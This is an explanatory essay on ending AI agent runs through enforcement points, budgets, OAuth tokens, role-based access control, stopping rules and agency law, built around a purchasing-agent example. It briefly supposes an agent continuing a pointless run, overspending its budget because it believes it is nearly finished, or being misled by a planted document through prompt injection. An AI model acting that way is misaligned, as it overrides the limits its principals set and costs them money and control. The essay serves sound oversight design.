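# Governing how long an AI agent keeps acting

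## Authorizing an action and authorizing a run

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. People give an agent a goal, and it works out the steps as it goes, sometimes hundreds of them. Governing how long it keeps acting means deciding when its authority to pursue a task ends and making sure the work then stops. This is hard because an agent can follow the rules at every step, even after the task should have ended. The agent may have used up its allowance, or nobody may need the result any more.

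Access control, the branch of computer security that decides who may do what to which resource, is the obvious place to look for ways to govern how long an agent keeps acting. Its basic unit is a single request, but an agent's task consists of many.

### Actions, effects and runs

Definitions of an agent differ in emphasis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, focuses on decisions the system makes while the model is running rather than rules a programmer wrote beforehand.

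An *action* is one use of a tool. Many actions only read something. An *effect* is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as an order placed or a file deleted. Some effects are hard or impossible to undo, but these seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model rated the calls and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one.

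A *run* is all the work that an agent and its sub-agents do for one assigned task, from start to end. A sub-agent is another agent that the first one gives part of the task. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that sleep most of the time and wake when an event arrives, and it calls each waking period a run. Under that narrower definition, a week-long task is a series of separate runs, none of which corresponds to what the person asked for.

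### How long agents work unattended

Most published figures measure the length of a *turn*, which starts with a person's prompt and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the person interrupts it. One run may contain many turns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, according to the same Anthropic study of autonomy. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

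A larger and later data set shows a similar pattern. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, from the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds, and one in ten took longer than 392 seconds, about six and a half minutes. The mean was 396 seconds, higher than the 90th percentile, because a few turns were very long. The agent's own loop made 87% of the calls to the model, and the rest came from users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the agent took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes over 100.

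Some published figures are much longer, but they need careful reading. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of users among OpenAI's own staff generate more than 60 hours of agent turns a day, but this total combines many agents working in parallel. An executive at the marketing agency Monks told Digiday, in *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, that some of its coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours. This may well be true, but it is the company's own account and not a measurement. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, expresses the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. As Anthropic points out, it does not measure how long the model runs.

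Turn lengths also exclude the time an agent spends waiting. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes a stock-ordering agent that gathers quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Its turns might add up to minutes, but the run lasts more than three weeks, during which the supplier may raise the price or stop answering. The example is an illustration, not evidence of how long runs typically last. But elapsed time matters more than active time in deciding when authority should end, because the facts behind the task can change while the agent waits.

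### One request, one decision

Suppose a procurement manager at a manufacturer tells a purchasing agent on Monday to find a new supplier for a part by Friday. The agent uses two sub-agents and may place sample orders of up to $500 each and $5,000 in total.

The manager has delegated part of her own authority to the agent under stated conditions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, calls this a *grant*. In its terms, *authority* is all the resources that someone may reach and all the effects that they may produce. A *permission* is one unit of a policy and allows one particular operation. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation, which lets a sensitive operation proceed or widens the grant.

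Suppose the agent decides to order a $300 sample. The model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names the ordering tool, the supplier, the part and the amount. Producing this text does not place the order. The software around the model sends the call as a request to an *enforcement point*, a component outside the model that allows or blocks actions. Here, it could be a gateway in front of the company's ordering system. The gateway first authenticates the sender by establishing which agent is making the request and on whose behalf. It then checks the request against a policy, the stored rules about who may do what. If the policy allows the request, the ordering system places the order; otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

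Because this component sits outside the model, it works whatever the model chooses. An instruction to spend no more than $500 influences the model's choice, but a gateway that rejects larger orders enforces the limit even if the model tries to exceed it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) similarly argues that once an agent has powerful tools, instructions in its prompt cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a document the agent reads.

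Ibrahim and Li define authorization as determining whether a principal (a person, agent or service that makes requests) may perform an action on a resource. In the relationship-based systems on which they build, this comes down to a test of membership:

Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*)

The requester is *u*, the object is *o*, and *ℓ* is a relation such as "owner" or "viewer". Users(*o*, *ℓ*) is the set of all users who have that relation to the object. Some systems add conditions, such as the time of day, that switch a relation on or off. The basic test considers only the requester, the relation and the object, not the task behind the request.

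### Roles

*Role-based access control*, or RBAC, is a common way of organising such a policy. An administrator does not hand out permissions to people one at a time. She attaches permissions to *roles*, which usually correspond to jobs, and assigns *users* to the roles. A *session* begins when a user logs in and activates some or all of her roles, and it ends when she logs out or the system times it out. During the session she holds the permissions of her active roles and no others:

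permissions(session) = the union of permissions(*r*) over all active roles *r*

The manufacturer could define a role called "sample buyer", give it permission to read supplier catalogues and place sample orders of up to $500, and assign the purchasing agent to it. Roles make permissions easier to manage. When a human buyer moves to another department, one change to her roles removes all the permissions that came with her old job. But jobs tend to last for years, while the agent's assignment ends on Friday.

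### OAuth

Roles work well inside one organisation, while OAuth lets a program act for a person at another service without giving it the person's password. OAuth has become the usual choice for agents. South explains that, to the service, an agent is a client application like any other. Developers have converged on OAuth 2.1 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting models to tools.

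Apart from the person there are three parties. The *client* is the program that wants access, in this case the purchasing agent. The *authorization server* signs people in and issues credentials. The *resource server* holds whatever the client wants to use, such as a supplier's ordering service. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The client asks the authorization server for one or more *scopes*. A scope is a string that names a kind of access, for example "orders:create".
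2. The manager signs in and consents.
3. The authorization server issues an *access token*, a credential tied to those scopes and to an expiry time. It may add a *refresh token*.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation.
5. When the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The manager does not have to do anything.

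Ibrahim and Li stress that scopes limit what an application may do on a user's behalf, while the resource server makes the authorization decision. If the manager herself may not buy from a certain supplier, her agent should not be able to either, even with a valid token that has the right scope.

The purchasing agent's access tokens last 60 minutes, so if it worked around the clock it would use 24 a day under one consent. South notes that long tasks can outlast the first access token, so they need a way to refresh it and a way to revoke credentials promptly. *Revocation* means that the authorization server invalidates a token before its expiry time, for instance because someone has stolen it or the manager has withdrawn her consent. *Introspection* is a query from the resource server to the authorization server about whether a token is still active. A resource server that skips this query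 and checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which could take up to an hour with 60-minute tokens.

### Wednesday, 14:00

At 14:00 on Wednesday the company cancels the programme that needs the part. The purchasing run then looks like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a new parts supplier by Friday |
| Limits | $500 per sample order, $5,000 in total |
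| Spent so far | $3,200 |
| In the queue | One $400 order, due to go out at 15:00 |
| Sub-agents | Two |
| Access tokens | All valid, 60 minutes each, with refresh |

The $400 order meets every rule the manager laid down. It is under $500, it would bring the total to $3,600, and the agent has the credentials to place it. If one of the tokens expires at 14:30, the agent can refresh it as usual. But the run should have ended at 14:00.

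South describes the central question for any service as whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this moment. To answer it, an enforcement point needs facts about one request. Whether the run should continue depends on facts about the task, such as how much of the allowance is left and whether anyone still wants a supplier. This second question can also need an answer when there is no request to check. If the agent and both sub-agents are waiting for quotes at 14:00, no enforcement point has anything to decide, but the run should still be over. A refusal also doesn't mean that a run has gone wrong. If the gateway rejects a $600 sample, the agent should look for a cheaper one.

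Authorizing an action and authorizing a run are in a sense one question, because a policy on actions could include the condition "and the task is still on", and ending a run has to mean, at some point, blocking the actions that would otherwise follow. But to check that condition, some system has to hold a record that the task exists, which requests belong to it and that it ended at 14:00. Several proposals call such a record a *mission*. The agent's role and scopes don't provide it. The work may also have spread by the time the task ends. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a queued message that a withdrawn approval should invalidate, and of a delegated agent that carries on after its parent has changed the plan.

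### When people did the work

A human buyer would have needed almost none of this. When she hears about the cancellation, she stops calling suppliers and takes the $400 order out of the queue. She keeps her right to place orders because she will need it the next day for another part. The company could tie access rights to her job and leave the judgement about each task to her.

Even under that arrangement, people carry on with pointless work, and scheduled scripts sometimes run for years after everyone who read their output has left. But a person works slowly, goes home in the evening and talks to colleagues, and a script only repeats steps that somebody wrote down. An agent has none of these limits unless someone builds them in.

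Users of coding agents still do some of this noticing. Anthropic's study of autonomy covered 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by users. In 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, in 7% because they had received enough help to go on alone, and in 5% because they wanted to change the requirements partway through. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. These interruptions reflect judgements about whether and how the work should continue, which an access policy would not have produced.

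Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in, which seems plausible, although harder tasks could also explain part of the rise. These figures come from interactive sessions, where the user is usually nearby. By contrast, the manager who gave the purchasing agent its task on Monday has no particular reason to be watching it on Wednesday afternoon, and whoever cancelled the programme may not know that the agent exists.

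## What it means for a run to use up its authority or lose its justification

The purchasing run should have ended on Wednesday because the company no longer needed the part. Spending the whole $5,000 would have been a separate reason to end it. A program can check by subtraction whether any money is left, but it would need information about the company's plans to tell whether anyone still needs the part.

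### Depletion

*Depletion* means that authority shrinks by a measured amount each time the run uses it, until none remains. Let *b* be the amount remaining and *c* the cost of the action that the agent wants to take:

The action may go ahead only if *c* ≤ *b*. Afterwards, *b* becomes *b* − *c*.

The purchasing agent starts on Monday with *b* = $5,000. By 14:00 on Wednesday it has spent $3,200, so *b* = $1,800. The queued $400 order passes the test and would leave $1,400. Placing an order reduces *b* but not the limit of $500 per order.

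The quantity could also be steps, computing time or irreversible effects, and a run can have several at once. The starting amount is a *budget*, a fixed quantity that a run may consume but cannot itself increase. Since *b* depends only on what the run has consumed, an enforcement point can track it without any information about the task. In practice, a run can be out of authority before *b* reaches zero. If $100 remains and the cheapest sample costs $150, the agent can't buy another.

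### Diminishing justification

*Diminishing justification* means that the reasons for letting the run continue weaken, however much it has spent. This is a judgement about the task and the world, including whether anyone still wants a supplier, whether the agent can still find one by Friday, and whether the remaining work is worth its cost.

The grounds can weaken gradually, for instance when several suppliers in a row turn out not to make the part. They can also fail at once, as they did when the company cancelled the programme. They can recover if the company reinstates it on Thursday. None of these events changes *b*. Spending may still affect the judgement indirectly, since the company usually learns less from a ninth sample than from the first.

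Operating systems have long enforced resource limits without assessing what a program is for or whether its work is still worth continuing. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that the concept of a *process*, the unit in which an operating system runs a program, doesn't include a goal or the value of continuing. Foster's argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but this seems a fair description of processes.

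Foster uses "budget" more broadly, to mean a constraint that the agent reasons about and may negotiate according to the value of its goal. This mixes the two conditions, because *b* would no longer limit the agent if the agent could enlarge it by arguing that its goal had become more important.

### Expiry, rate limits, attenuation and revocation

Several familiar controls also restrict or end authority, and they are easily confused with a run using up its authority or losing its justification. *Expiry* ends authority at a set time, however much the run has done. *Revocation* ends it only when somebody decides to withdraw it. A *rate limit* caps what a client may do in a given period, and the allowance refills when the next period starts. *Attenuation* means passing on authority no wider than one's own, as when an agent lets a sub-agent order from only one supplier.

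In each of the following cases, the control does not block the run, but all or part of the run has lost its budget or its justification.

| Control | Situation | Budget | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry on Friday | By Thursday noon the agent has spent $5,000 and has not found a supplier | Used up | Still good |
| Rate limit of two orders an hour | The agent has placed twelve $400 orders in six hours and now wants to place another | $200 left, too little | Still good |
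| Attenuation | A sub-agent may order from one supplier only, and that supplier has just stopped making the part | Money left | Gone for this sub-agent |
| Revocation | At 14:30 on Wednesday nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority, although the company has cancelled the programme | $1,800 left | Gone |

A run can also lose its access while it still has a reason to continue. If the security team revokes the run's token because it was stolen, the run still has a budget and a purpose, and it can continue as soon as it has a new token.

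### When another step is worth taking

Two fields of research offer a more exact way to judge whether a run should continue. *Optimal stopping* is the branch of probability theory that asks when to end a process whose payoff changes as it goes on. *Metareasoning* is the study of how a program should decide how much to compute before it acts. Applied to an agent, their basic rule is:

Continue while *G* > *c* + *H*

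*G* is the expected gain from the next step, *c* is its cost and *H* is its expected harm. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) states the rule without *H*, saying that a program should gather evidence that bears on its choice and stop when the cost of computing outweighs the benefit. The paper can leave out harm because its steps are simulations, but an agent's steps can have effects outside the agent, so the rule here has to include *H*.

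Collecting price quotes is a good example, which economists have studied since Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961). Stigler imagines a market where half the sellers ask $2 and the other half $3. A buyer who gets one quote pays $2.50 on average. The expected lowest price is $2.25 with two quotes, $2.125 with three and $2.0625 with four, so each extra quote saves half as much as the one before.

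Suppose the manufacturer needs 480 units, and the agent has one quote and can get more for $25 each. The expected savings are then:

| Further quote | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $25 | $95 |
| 2 | $60 | $25 | $35 |
| 3 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| 4 | $15 | $25 | −$10 |

The agent should stop after the third additional quote. If quotes count towards the $5,000 and the agent has spent $3,200 in total after buying these three, the remaining $1,800 would pay for another 72. The budget check would allow all of them, although none would be worth its price.

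The risk of harm can change when an agent should stop. Suppose each request sends the part's drawings to another firm, with a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the company $1,000. This adds $10 of expected harm to the cost of each request. The total cost of the third quote is now $35, which exceeds its expected saving of $30, so the agent should stop after the second.

These savings are averages, worked out before the agent has seen any prices. If it reads each quote as it arrives, the expected saving from another quote depends on the prices it has already seen. Once it has a $2 quote, another one can't save anything, so it should stop. If it has seen only $3 quotes, the next one has an even chance of saving $1 on each of 480 units, an expected saving of $240. So even if two agents have spent the same amount, one may have more reason to continue than the other.

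Hay and colleagues treat a budget as an optional constraint, separate from the stopping rule. Their results also show why a run might need one even if its stopping rule were perfect. They describe a choice between an option known to succeed half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can run trials of the uncertain option. If successes and failures balance, the evidence favours neither rate, and when each trial uses few enough resources, the best policy is to run another. The balance can persist for any number of trials, although long sequences become exponentially less likely. A program that stops optimally will therefore sometimes use more resources on a decision than the decision is worth.

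Hay and colleagues can bound the average number of steps. It is at most the value of perfect information (what knowing everything relevant would be worth) divided by the cost of a step. In the quotes example, knowing every seller's price in advance would save $240 on average, so at $25 per quote the best policy buys at most 9.6 further quotes on average. A single unlucky run could still buy more, and only a budget would prevent that.

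### Steps that pay off later

This rule can stop a run too early because it looks only one step ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, gives an example. A person receives 1 if she stops now, 0 if she stops after one more step, 2 if she stops after two, and nothing if she goes on longer. Looking only one step ahead, she compares 1 with 0, stops, and misses the 2.

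The purchasing agent could easily face the same problem. Suppose a $300 sample is useless until a laboratory tests it for another $200, and the test result would be worth $900 to the company. Under the one-step rule, the agent would not buy the sample because the purchase gains nothing by itself, even though buying and testing it would leave the company $400 better off.

Hay and colleagues explain that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one piece of evidence to change a decision. They also prove that whenever the one-step rule favours continuing, the optimal policy continues too. An agent with sound estimates therefore needs to look further ahead only when the rule favours stopping. The textbook chapter suggests doing this gradually, looking two steps ahead and then three.

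Sometimes looking one step ahead is enough. The chapter calls a problem *monotone* if, once stopping is the right choice under the one-step rule, it remains so whatever happens next. It proves that the one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a limited number of steps. The quotes in the table are such a problem, because the savings only fall while the cost stays at $25. The last supplier's quote isn't worth buying, so it can't be a reason to buy the one before it, and the same argument applies to each earlier quote back to the fourth.

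For the sample and its test, the agent has to value the whole remaining plan. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) treats further planning this way. It compares the long-term cost of acting now with that of thinking more, assuming the program makes the best choices afterwards. In one example, a sandstorm is approaching a Mars rover. More planning improves the rover's next move, but it uses power and leaves the rover exposed.

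Lin concludes that finding the best answer is impractical. Working out how long to plan also takes time, so the program would have to decide how long to spend on that, and so on without end. It might even have to finish planning to find out whether planning was worthwhile. Lin's own algorithms therefore go back to looking one step ahead but repeat the calculation at every step, and they performed well in his experiments. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly notes that one-step methods have outperformed planners that don't reason about their own computation. Stopping too soon could do more harm in a run than in planning, though, because a planner can think again at its next move, while a run may need someone to notice that it ended and restart it.

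Valuing a whole plan also makes the estimate less reliable. A plan might have ten steps that must all succeed, a payoff of $1,000, and a cost of $200 whether or not it works. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the plan works about 35% of the time and gains about $150 on average. At 80% per step, it works only about 11% of the time and loses more than $90 on average. An agent could easily mistake 80% for 90%. It could also justify continuing a pointless run by imagining a payoff far enough in the future, though a budget would limit the loss.

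### Hard cases

**A run can have money left but no purpose.** After the cancellation, $1,800 remains, but another sample is worth nothing to the company, so the agent should stop looking for a supplier. It shouldn't stop acting altogether, because then the $400 order would go out at 15:00. The most useful things it can do now are remove that order from the queue and tell the sub-agents to stop. The agent therefore needs some authority to close the work down even when it has no reason left to pursue the goal.

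**Budget spent one step from completion.** Suppose the agent has spent $4,850, has $150 left, and needs one more sample, for $200, to choose between two finalists. The sample may well be worth buying, but the enforcement point should still block the order, and the agent should ask the manager for more money. If the agent could exceed its budget whenever it believed it was nearly finished, the limit would depend on how optimistic the agent was. The $4,850 is not a reason to continue either, since spending another $200 won't recover it. Foster recommends predicting such shortfalls so that an agent can simplify its approach or ask for more resources before it runs out. Here, the agent could have ordered fewer samples from suppliers with little chance of winning.

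An agent may reach its goal before its stopping rule would end the run. By Tuesday the agent has found a supplier who meets the specification at $3 a unit. The manager asked for a supplier and now has one, so the run seems to be over. Yet the stopping rule favours getting another quote, because an even chance of a $2 price is worth $240. Whether the agent should stop depends on whether the manager wanted an acceptable supplier or the cheapest one, and her instruction doesn't specify which. Foster observes that people often state goals incompletely in ordinary language, and lists when a goal is satisfied among the questions that existing software doesn't address. The manager could avoid the problem by saying on Monday what would count as finished.

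A supplier's website returns an error, and the agent retries every minute. Each attempt does no harm and costs almost nothing, so a dollar budget barely shrinks. If the agent treats the cost as exactly zero, even a tiny chance of success will seem to justify another attempt. The bound on the average number of steps also fails here, because it divides by the cost of a step.

The agent can leave the loop by giving each attempt a realistic cost and learning from its failures. A standard formula, which Hay and colleagues use in one of their models, estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely at the start and that the true rate stays fixed. After ten failures, the chance is one in twelve. If a success is worth $30 and each attempt costs 50 cents in computing, the agent should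 give up after 58 failures, a little under an hour. The formula would mislead the agent if the site were only down for scheduled maintenance, so a limit on the number of attempts is a useful backup.

**A task that becomes more valuable midway.** On Wednesday morning, before the cancellation, the manufacturer's current supplier announces that it is closing. Finding a replacement is now urgent, and the manager might be willing to pay $10,000 for samples. The agent has a stronger reason to continue, but its limit *b* is still $1,800. It should tell her what has changed and let her decide whether to raise the limit. She may know something it doesn't, such as that another department has already found a replacement.

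### The rule in agency law

Lawyers have long had to decide when one person's authority to act for another ends. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the American rules. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority can end as the two have agreed. It also ends when circumstances change so that the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action.

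The first part of this rule covers a deadline or a spending limit, while the second is close to diminishing justification. If a human buyer hears about the cancellation at 14:10, her authority to place the $400 order ends then, although nobody has told her to stop. Section 2.01 supports this reading, because it bases authority on what the agent reasonably believes at the time of acting. The manager's approval on Monday therefore doesn't settle whether the buyer may order on Wednesday. If the buyer had heard nothing and had no reason to suspect a change, she would probably still have authority at 15:00. Similarly, under section 3.10, explicit revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it.

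Even after this authority ends, an agent can keep *apparent authority* under Section 3.11 for as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. A supplier that doesn't know about the cancellation might therefore be able to hold the company to the $400 purchase.

The Restatement describes relationships between persons, so section 3.09 can serve as a design model for software agents but doesn't obviously apply to them as a rule. A serious difficulty with this model is that it relies on the agent's own judgement. The word "should" does set an outside standard, and a court can later ask what a reasonable buyer would have concluded. But an enforcement point has to allow or block the order before it goes out.

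The purchasing agent may also make this judgement badly. It might never receive the news. It might abandon work the manager still wants because a document, perhaps planted by an attacker, falsely reports a cancellation. Or it might overvalue its remaining plan and conclude that she would want it to finish. Giving the judgement to another component would remove the conflict between the agent's roles, but that component would still need reliable evidence about the programme. A limit agreed in advance avoids this problem because anyone can check whether the agent has spent $5,000, but it covers only what the manager thought of on Monday.

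## Whether roles and OAuth scopes can express a run that must end

The purchasing agent already has the role "sample buyer" and a set of OAuth scopes, and the company could most easily add the $5,000 spending limit to one of these. Neither can enforce the limit alone, because neither keeps a running total. Both can come close with help from another component, and working through each attempt shows what that component has to do.

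### Nine orders or ten

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, describe core role-based access control, the minimum that any role-based system must include. The current standard listed by NIST, the US standards agency, is a 2012 text with the same two main parts as the 2001 proposal. In the core model, the CheckAccess function determines whether a session may perform an operation on an object. Ferraiolo and colleagues treat users as people for simplicity but note that the concept could also cover autonomous agents.

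Suppose the agent starts on Monday with the full $5,000 and places only $500 orders. The case against roles then has three premises:

1. Core role-based control decides from the session's active roles and the permissions attached to them.
2. If two histories leave those roles and permissions the same, an identical request gets the same answer after either history.
3. A $5,000 limit has to allow the tenth $500 order and block an identical eleventh.

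Let *S*(*h*) be the roles and permissions after history *h*, and let *D* be the decision on the next $500 order. Placing an order doesn't change anyone's roles, so *S*(nine orders) = *S*(ten orders), and therefore:

*D*(*S*(nine orders)) = *D*(*S*(ten orders))

The limit requires "allow" on the left and "block" on the right, so the core model cannot express it.

The limit of $500 per order doesn't have this problem. The amount appears in the request, so the company can define "place an order of up to $500" as an operation and give the role permission for it.

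If a system that ignores history allows an order once, it will allow the same order any number of times. Such a system can therefore guarantee that the total never exceeds $5,000 only by blocking every order.

Ferraiolo and colleagues allow the protected objects to be "exhaustible system resources", such as disk space or processor time, but a permission in their model pairs an operation with an object and includes no quantity. A full disk will reject further files, but when it fills depends on how much everyone has stored on it, and one run could have used nearly all of the space.

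### What a monitor has to remember

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a violation. The monitor can't see the future, so it has to judge a sequence of actions from its beginning. Schneider shows that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. If *G* is the set of sequences that a policy allows, then *G* is a safety property when every forbidden sequence σ goes wrong at some definite point:

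If σ ∉ *G*, then for some *i*, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *G* for every τ

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. The $5,000 limit has this form. An eleventh $500 order takes the total to $5,500, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make the sequence acceptable. Even a refund wouldn't help, because the limit applies at every moment.

A monitor can therefore enforce the limit if it keeps track of what the agent has spent. Schneider describes monitors as automata, machines with a memory and rules for updating it. Here the memory could be a single number, the remaining balance *b*, and the depletion rule would be the only updating rule needed. The monitor stops any order that costs more than *b* and deducts the price of every other order from *b*. Schneider's monitors end the whole program when they detect a violation, but he explains that having them report an error instead,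 as the company's gateway does, would not change which policies they can enforce.

Schneider also writes ordinary access control as an automaton, whose memory is mainly a set of rights. Ordinary operations only read this set, while administrative steps, such as granting or removing a right, update it. So a monitor can easily enforce the $5,000 limit, but core role-based control stores rights instead of spending. Basin (2012), summarising Schneider's result, likewise includes history-based access control among the policies that a monitor can enforce. Usage control is a family of access models that adds a memory of past activity.

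No such monitor can enforce every part of ending a run. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else between taking a customer's payment and providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide the service. Similarly, a monitor could block the purchasing agent's orders but couldn't make it tell its sub-agents to stop. A deadline for telling them wouldn't help, because stopping the agent wouldn't keep the deadline from passing.

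*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, makes the broader claim that static permissions cannot govern agents, because no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. The proof relies on the halting problem, the classic result that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. But a monitor doesn't need this prediction, since it can wait until the agent attempts the action and then block it. Core role-based control has a more basic problem, because it gives the wrong answer on the eleventh order even though all the relevant facts are already in the past.

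### Eleven roles

The argument assumes that placing an order doesn't change the agent's roles, but the company could set up its system so that it does. It could define eleven roles, from "ten orders left" down to "none left", and give all except the last permission to place a $500 order. The agent starts with "ten orders left". After each order, a program replaces the agent's current role with the next one down. The agent has the role "none left" after its tenth order, so CheckAccess blocks the eleventh.

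This works, but the standard treats assigning and removing roles as administrative functions, and nothing in the core model calls them when an operation finishes. The outside program has to detect each order, look up the current role and work out the next one. The roles only store the balance, so the program could just as well keep the count itself with two roles, one that may order and one that may not.

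The program also has to take the old roles away. If the agent kept all eleven, it could activate "ten orders left" again, since users choose which of their assigned roles to activate. Schneider requires that a monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's memory, and here that memory is the role assignments. Also, if both sub-agents place an order while the role is "one order left", both orders could go through before the program changes the role.

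Real orders vary in price. Counted in cents, the balance can be anything from 0 to 500,000, so the scheme needs 500,001 roles. Most of them would carry the same permissions, because any balance of $500 or more allows any single order up to $500, but the company still can't merge them. With $3,000.00 left, the agent can place six more $500 orders, while with $2,999.99 left it can place only five. Any two balances differ in this way, because a series of orders that adds up to the larger one would overspend the smaller. A 19-bit counter can represent every balance. Schneider likewise recommends replacing the list of states with variables when an automaton has too many states to draw.

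### Roles with time limits

Later models kept some record of how a role had been used. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) lets an administrator restrict when a role is available, how long it may be active in total and how many times users may activate it. In one example, a part-time employee may use a role only between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days, and for no more than two hours per session. Once users have used up a role's total active time, the system ends any current activations and allows no more.

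This is depletion, so at least one role-based model can express it. But the model measures time and activations, not money. Limiting the purchasing role to ten activations would not by itself limit the agent to ten orders, because a role stays active until something deactivates it, and the agent could place any number of orders in the meantime. To enforce a ten-order limit, the gateway would have to deactivate the role after every order.

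Even then, ten activations would only approximate the limit. If every sample cost $300, the agent would have to stop after spending $3,000. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the intended one, but forbids some acceptable behaviour. Here, the agent could not spend the last $2,000. A company might accept that to avoid tracking prices.

The company must also decide whose activations to count together. Joshi and colleagues allow a limit on the role as a whole or on each user of it. If the agent and its two sub-agents count as three users with ten activations each, they can place 30 orders and spend $15,000. A limit on the role avoids this, but every human buyer with the role "sample buyer" then draws on the same ten activations, so the run would need its own role.

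*Dynamic separation of duty* is another candidate. An administrator chooses a set of roles and a number *n*, and no session may have *n* or more of those roles active at once. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a supervisor must drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor, which forces her to close the cash drawer. They argue that such rules keep permissions from outlasting the duty that requires them. This holds for the cashier, but only because she wants to switch to a conflicting role. The purchasing agent has no reason to switch when its task ends. The company could use the rule to stop the agent from placing and approving orders in the same session, but the rule depends only on which roles are active, so it applies the same way to the tenth and eleventh orders.

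### A limit in a scope

The company can define a scope that states a limit, such as "orders up to 5000", if the server that receives it can interpret the text. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the working group that maintains OAuth, describes scopes as binary, in that the user either grants a permission or doesn't, and goes slightly too far in concluding that they cannot express limits on rate or volume. But a scope can't keep track of how much remains. As Ibrahim and Li point out, the contents of a token stay fixed once the authorization server has issued it, so the token that the agent presents with its eleventh order could be identical to the one it presented with its tenth.

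OAuth is more flexible than core role-based control, however, because it doesn't define how the resource server decides whether to allow a request. A supplier's server can keep its own running total of orders and block any that would take the total over $5,000.

Suppose the agent orders directly from two suppliers whose servers both accept this scope. Each server correctly counts the orders it receives and blocks the eleventh $500 order. But neither server counts orders placed with the other supplier, so the agent can place ten orders with each and spend $10,000 in total. With *n* suppliers, it could spend $5,000 × *n*.

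Chen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a business trip. A user sets a total of 100 units without saying how to divide it, and a travel assistant delegates the flight and the hotel to two agents in separately run systems. Each booking may be within the limit while the two together exceed it. They find no standard way for separate systems to enforce one shared total. More generally, South concludes that OAuth 2.1 works well for agents inside one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents work across organisations or on their own for long periods, both of which the purchasing agent does.

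### Shorter tokens, richer tokens and more questions

Several features of OAuth could help, and the simplest is a shorter token lifetime. If access tokens lasted five minutes instead of 60, the agent would have to refresh them 288 times a day instead of 24, and the authorization server could refuse any of those requests. But a refresh request doesn't include the run's spending, so the server would have no basis for refusing when the money ran out. The agent could also place several orders within five minutes. A shorter lifetime makes a decision to end the run take effect sooner, but someone still has to make that decision.

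RFC 9396, an OAuth extension usually called Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the bare string with structured details. Chen and colleagues give the example of a $50 payment to a named recipient. The company could define a field for the $5,000 total in the same way. Both suppliers would then interpret the limit identically, but they would still have no shared record of what the agent had spent.

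Chen and colleagues call the extension static because the client has to know the details when it asks for authorization, while an agent may learn a price only partway through its task. They suggest a possible version in which the user approves a maximum and the authorization server checks each later request against it. The purchasing agent would then request a separate token for every order, and the server would keep a running balance, deducting each price from the $5,000 before issuing the token. This could enforce the total across both suppliers if each token could be used for only one order. Ordinary access tokens work repeatedly until they expire, so a supplier would have to record which ones it had already accepted.

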